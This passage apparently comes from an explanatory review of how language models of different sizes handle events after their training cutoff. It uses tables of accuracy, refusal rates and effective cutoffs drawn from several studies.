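| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 37% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly more than its smaller version's in absolute terms but less as a share of its earlier accuracy, and GPT-4o remained more accurate. The task also changes at the cutoff, since a model may remember the outcome of an old question but has to forecast the outcome of a new one. Zhu and colleagues used the release date instead of the cutoff, so their "before" figures include some questions that the models had to forecast.

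Scores can also change over time for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on a set of news questions ending in 2020 and found that both did better on questions from later years. However, both did worse at predicting the citations of more recent papers.

### Closed-book questions

The gap widens most clearly when models have to answer from memory. The table below compares six pairs of models on the news questions that Pęzik and colleagues wrote for LLMLagBench, which are scored from 0 to 2. Each cell lists the smaller model first, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon don't publish the sizes of the models in the last three pairs.

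| Models | Score before the first break | Refused after the last break | Date of the last break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 and 27 billion | 0.36, 1.11 | 13%, 46% | Jan 2024, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | 0.56, 1.44 | 81%, 86% | Mar 2023, Sep 2023 |
| gpt-oss, 20 and 120 billion | 0.34, 0.72 | 28%, 32% | Jul 2023, Sep 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.09, 1.46 | 96%, 99% | Sep 2023, Oct 2023 |
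| Claude 3 Haiku and Opus | 0.86, 1.52 | 97%, 96% | Jan 2023, Aug 2023 |
| Nova Lite and Nova Pro | 0.35, 1.11 | 86%, 91% | Feb 2023, May 2024 |

On events after its last break, the larger Gemma model scored 0.13, about as low as the smaller one's 0.14. But the difference between old and new events is 0.98 for the larger model and 0.22 for the smaller one. A larger model retains more of the text it has read, but its size can't give it information from text it hasn't read. The closed-book gap can therefore widen with size just because larger models do better on material from before the cutoff.

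Excluding refusals, the larger Gemma model did slightly better than the smaller one. If every refusal scored 0, the larger model averaged about 0.24 on the questions it answered, and the smaller one about 0.16. The comparison is rough because the two periods start four months apart.

Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models refuse less after the cutoff and are therefore more likely to make things up. This fits the Gemma pair, but in the other five pairs the refusal rates differ by five points or less, and Claude 3 Haiku refused slightly more than Opus. The developer seems to matter more than size, since Llama 3.1 8B refused 81% of questions after its last break, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b refused 32%.

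The dates in the last column suggest that size does help with the months just before a cutoff. In all six pairs, the larger model's last break comes later, by between one month and fifteen, even though the developer gives both models the same cutoff in each of the five pairs with stated cutoffs. Training data contains few documents about the months just before a cutoff, and larger models are better at remembering facts from only a few documents. A larger model may therefore know more about those months, which would bring its effective cutoff closer to the stated one. The algorithm may also have more trouble placing a break when a model's scores are low throughout.

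Guan and colleagues found something similar with medical guidelines. Larger models chose the current recommendation more often, and smaller ones more often picked an option that had never been right. But every model was less accurate on more recent guidelines.

Models trained only on historical text are an extreme test, because their cutoffs lie a century back. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, described events to several such models and asked for the year and some further detail. These are the shares of events that the models got right, in their versions trained to answer questions:

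| Model | Weights | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |

The largest model recalls by far the most about events before its training cutoff, but every model recalls very little about later events. The models differ in more than size, however. They were trained on different texts, and talkie scored only 2.9% before its developers trained it to follow instructions. Even the few correct answers about later events may come from later text that slipped into the training data. For example, TypewriterLM could recall the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918, which Luo and colleagues traced to later volumes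 of a series that began before 1913.

### What larger models can work out

A larger model has learned more about the things a new name resembles, so it should guess better. The test by Ye and colleagues on the OLMo 2 family supports this. When model size increased from 7 billion to 32 billion weights, accuracy rose by 10 points on questions about web text in the training data and by 13 points on the full set of current events questions. The gap between the two sets narrowed slightly, from 22.6 points to 19.7.

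None of the three models had read about these events, so the larger ones must have been better at finding the most plausible of four options. LLMLagBench uses free answers, which leave no options to eliminate, and this is probably why the two tests give conflicting results.

Larger models might also be less sensitive to unfamiliar style. Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in 19th-century prose. GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM scored about four points higher on it than on the same kinds of questions in modern English, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The score of talkie, the largest historical model, did not change significantly. But talkie also has the latest cutoff of the three historical models, so modern prose may be more familiar to it.

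The evidence on definitions is less clear. Self-distillation beat fine-tuning only in the models with more than 3 billion weights, which suggests that larger models make better use of text in their prompts. But in the perplexity tests by Padmanabhan and colleagues, a definition lowered the loss by 0.35 nats per token for GPT-Neo and by only 0.18 for Llama 2, which is more than five times as large. This doesn't show that Llama 2 used the definitions less well, because it started from a much lower perplexity and its training data, which ran to September 2022, may already have covered some of the entities from that year.

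Even strong recent models need the updated text in the prompt when the answer depends on a change made after their training data was collected. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on German laws amended after the models' cutoffs. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction by email in February 2025. The old law required a signed letter, but an email has been enough since January 2025, so a model that has learned the old law well will confidently give the wrong answer. Both models did very badly on such questions without any documents, but improved substantially when a retrieval system added the version of the law in force on the relevant date to the prompt. Ordinary web search helped less reliably.
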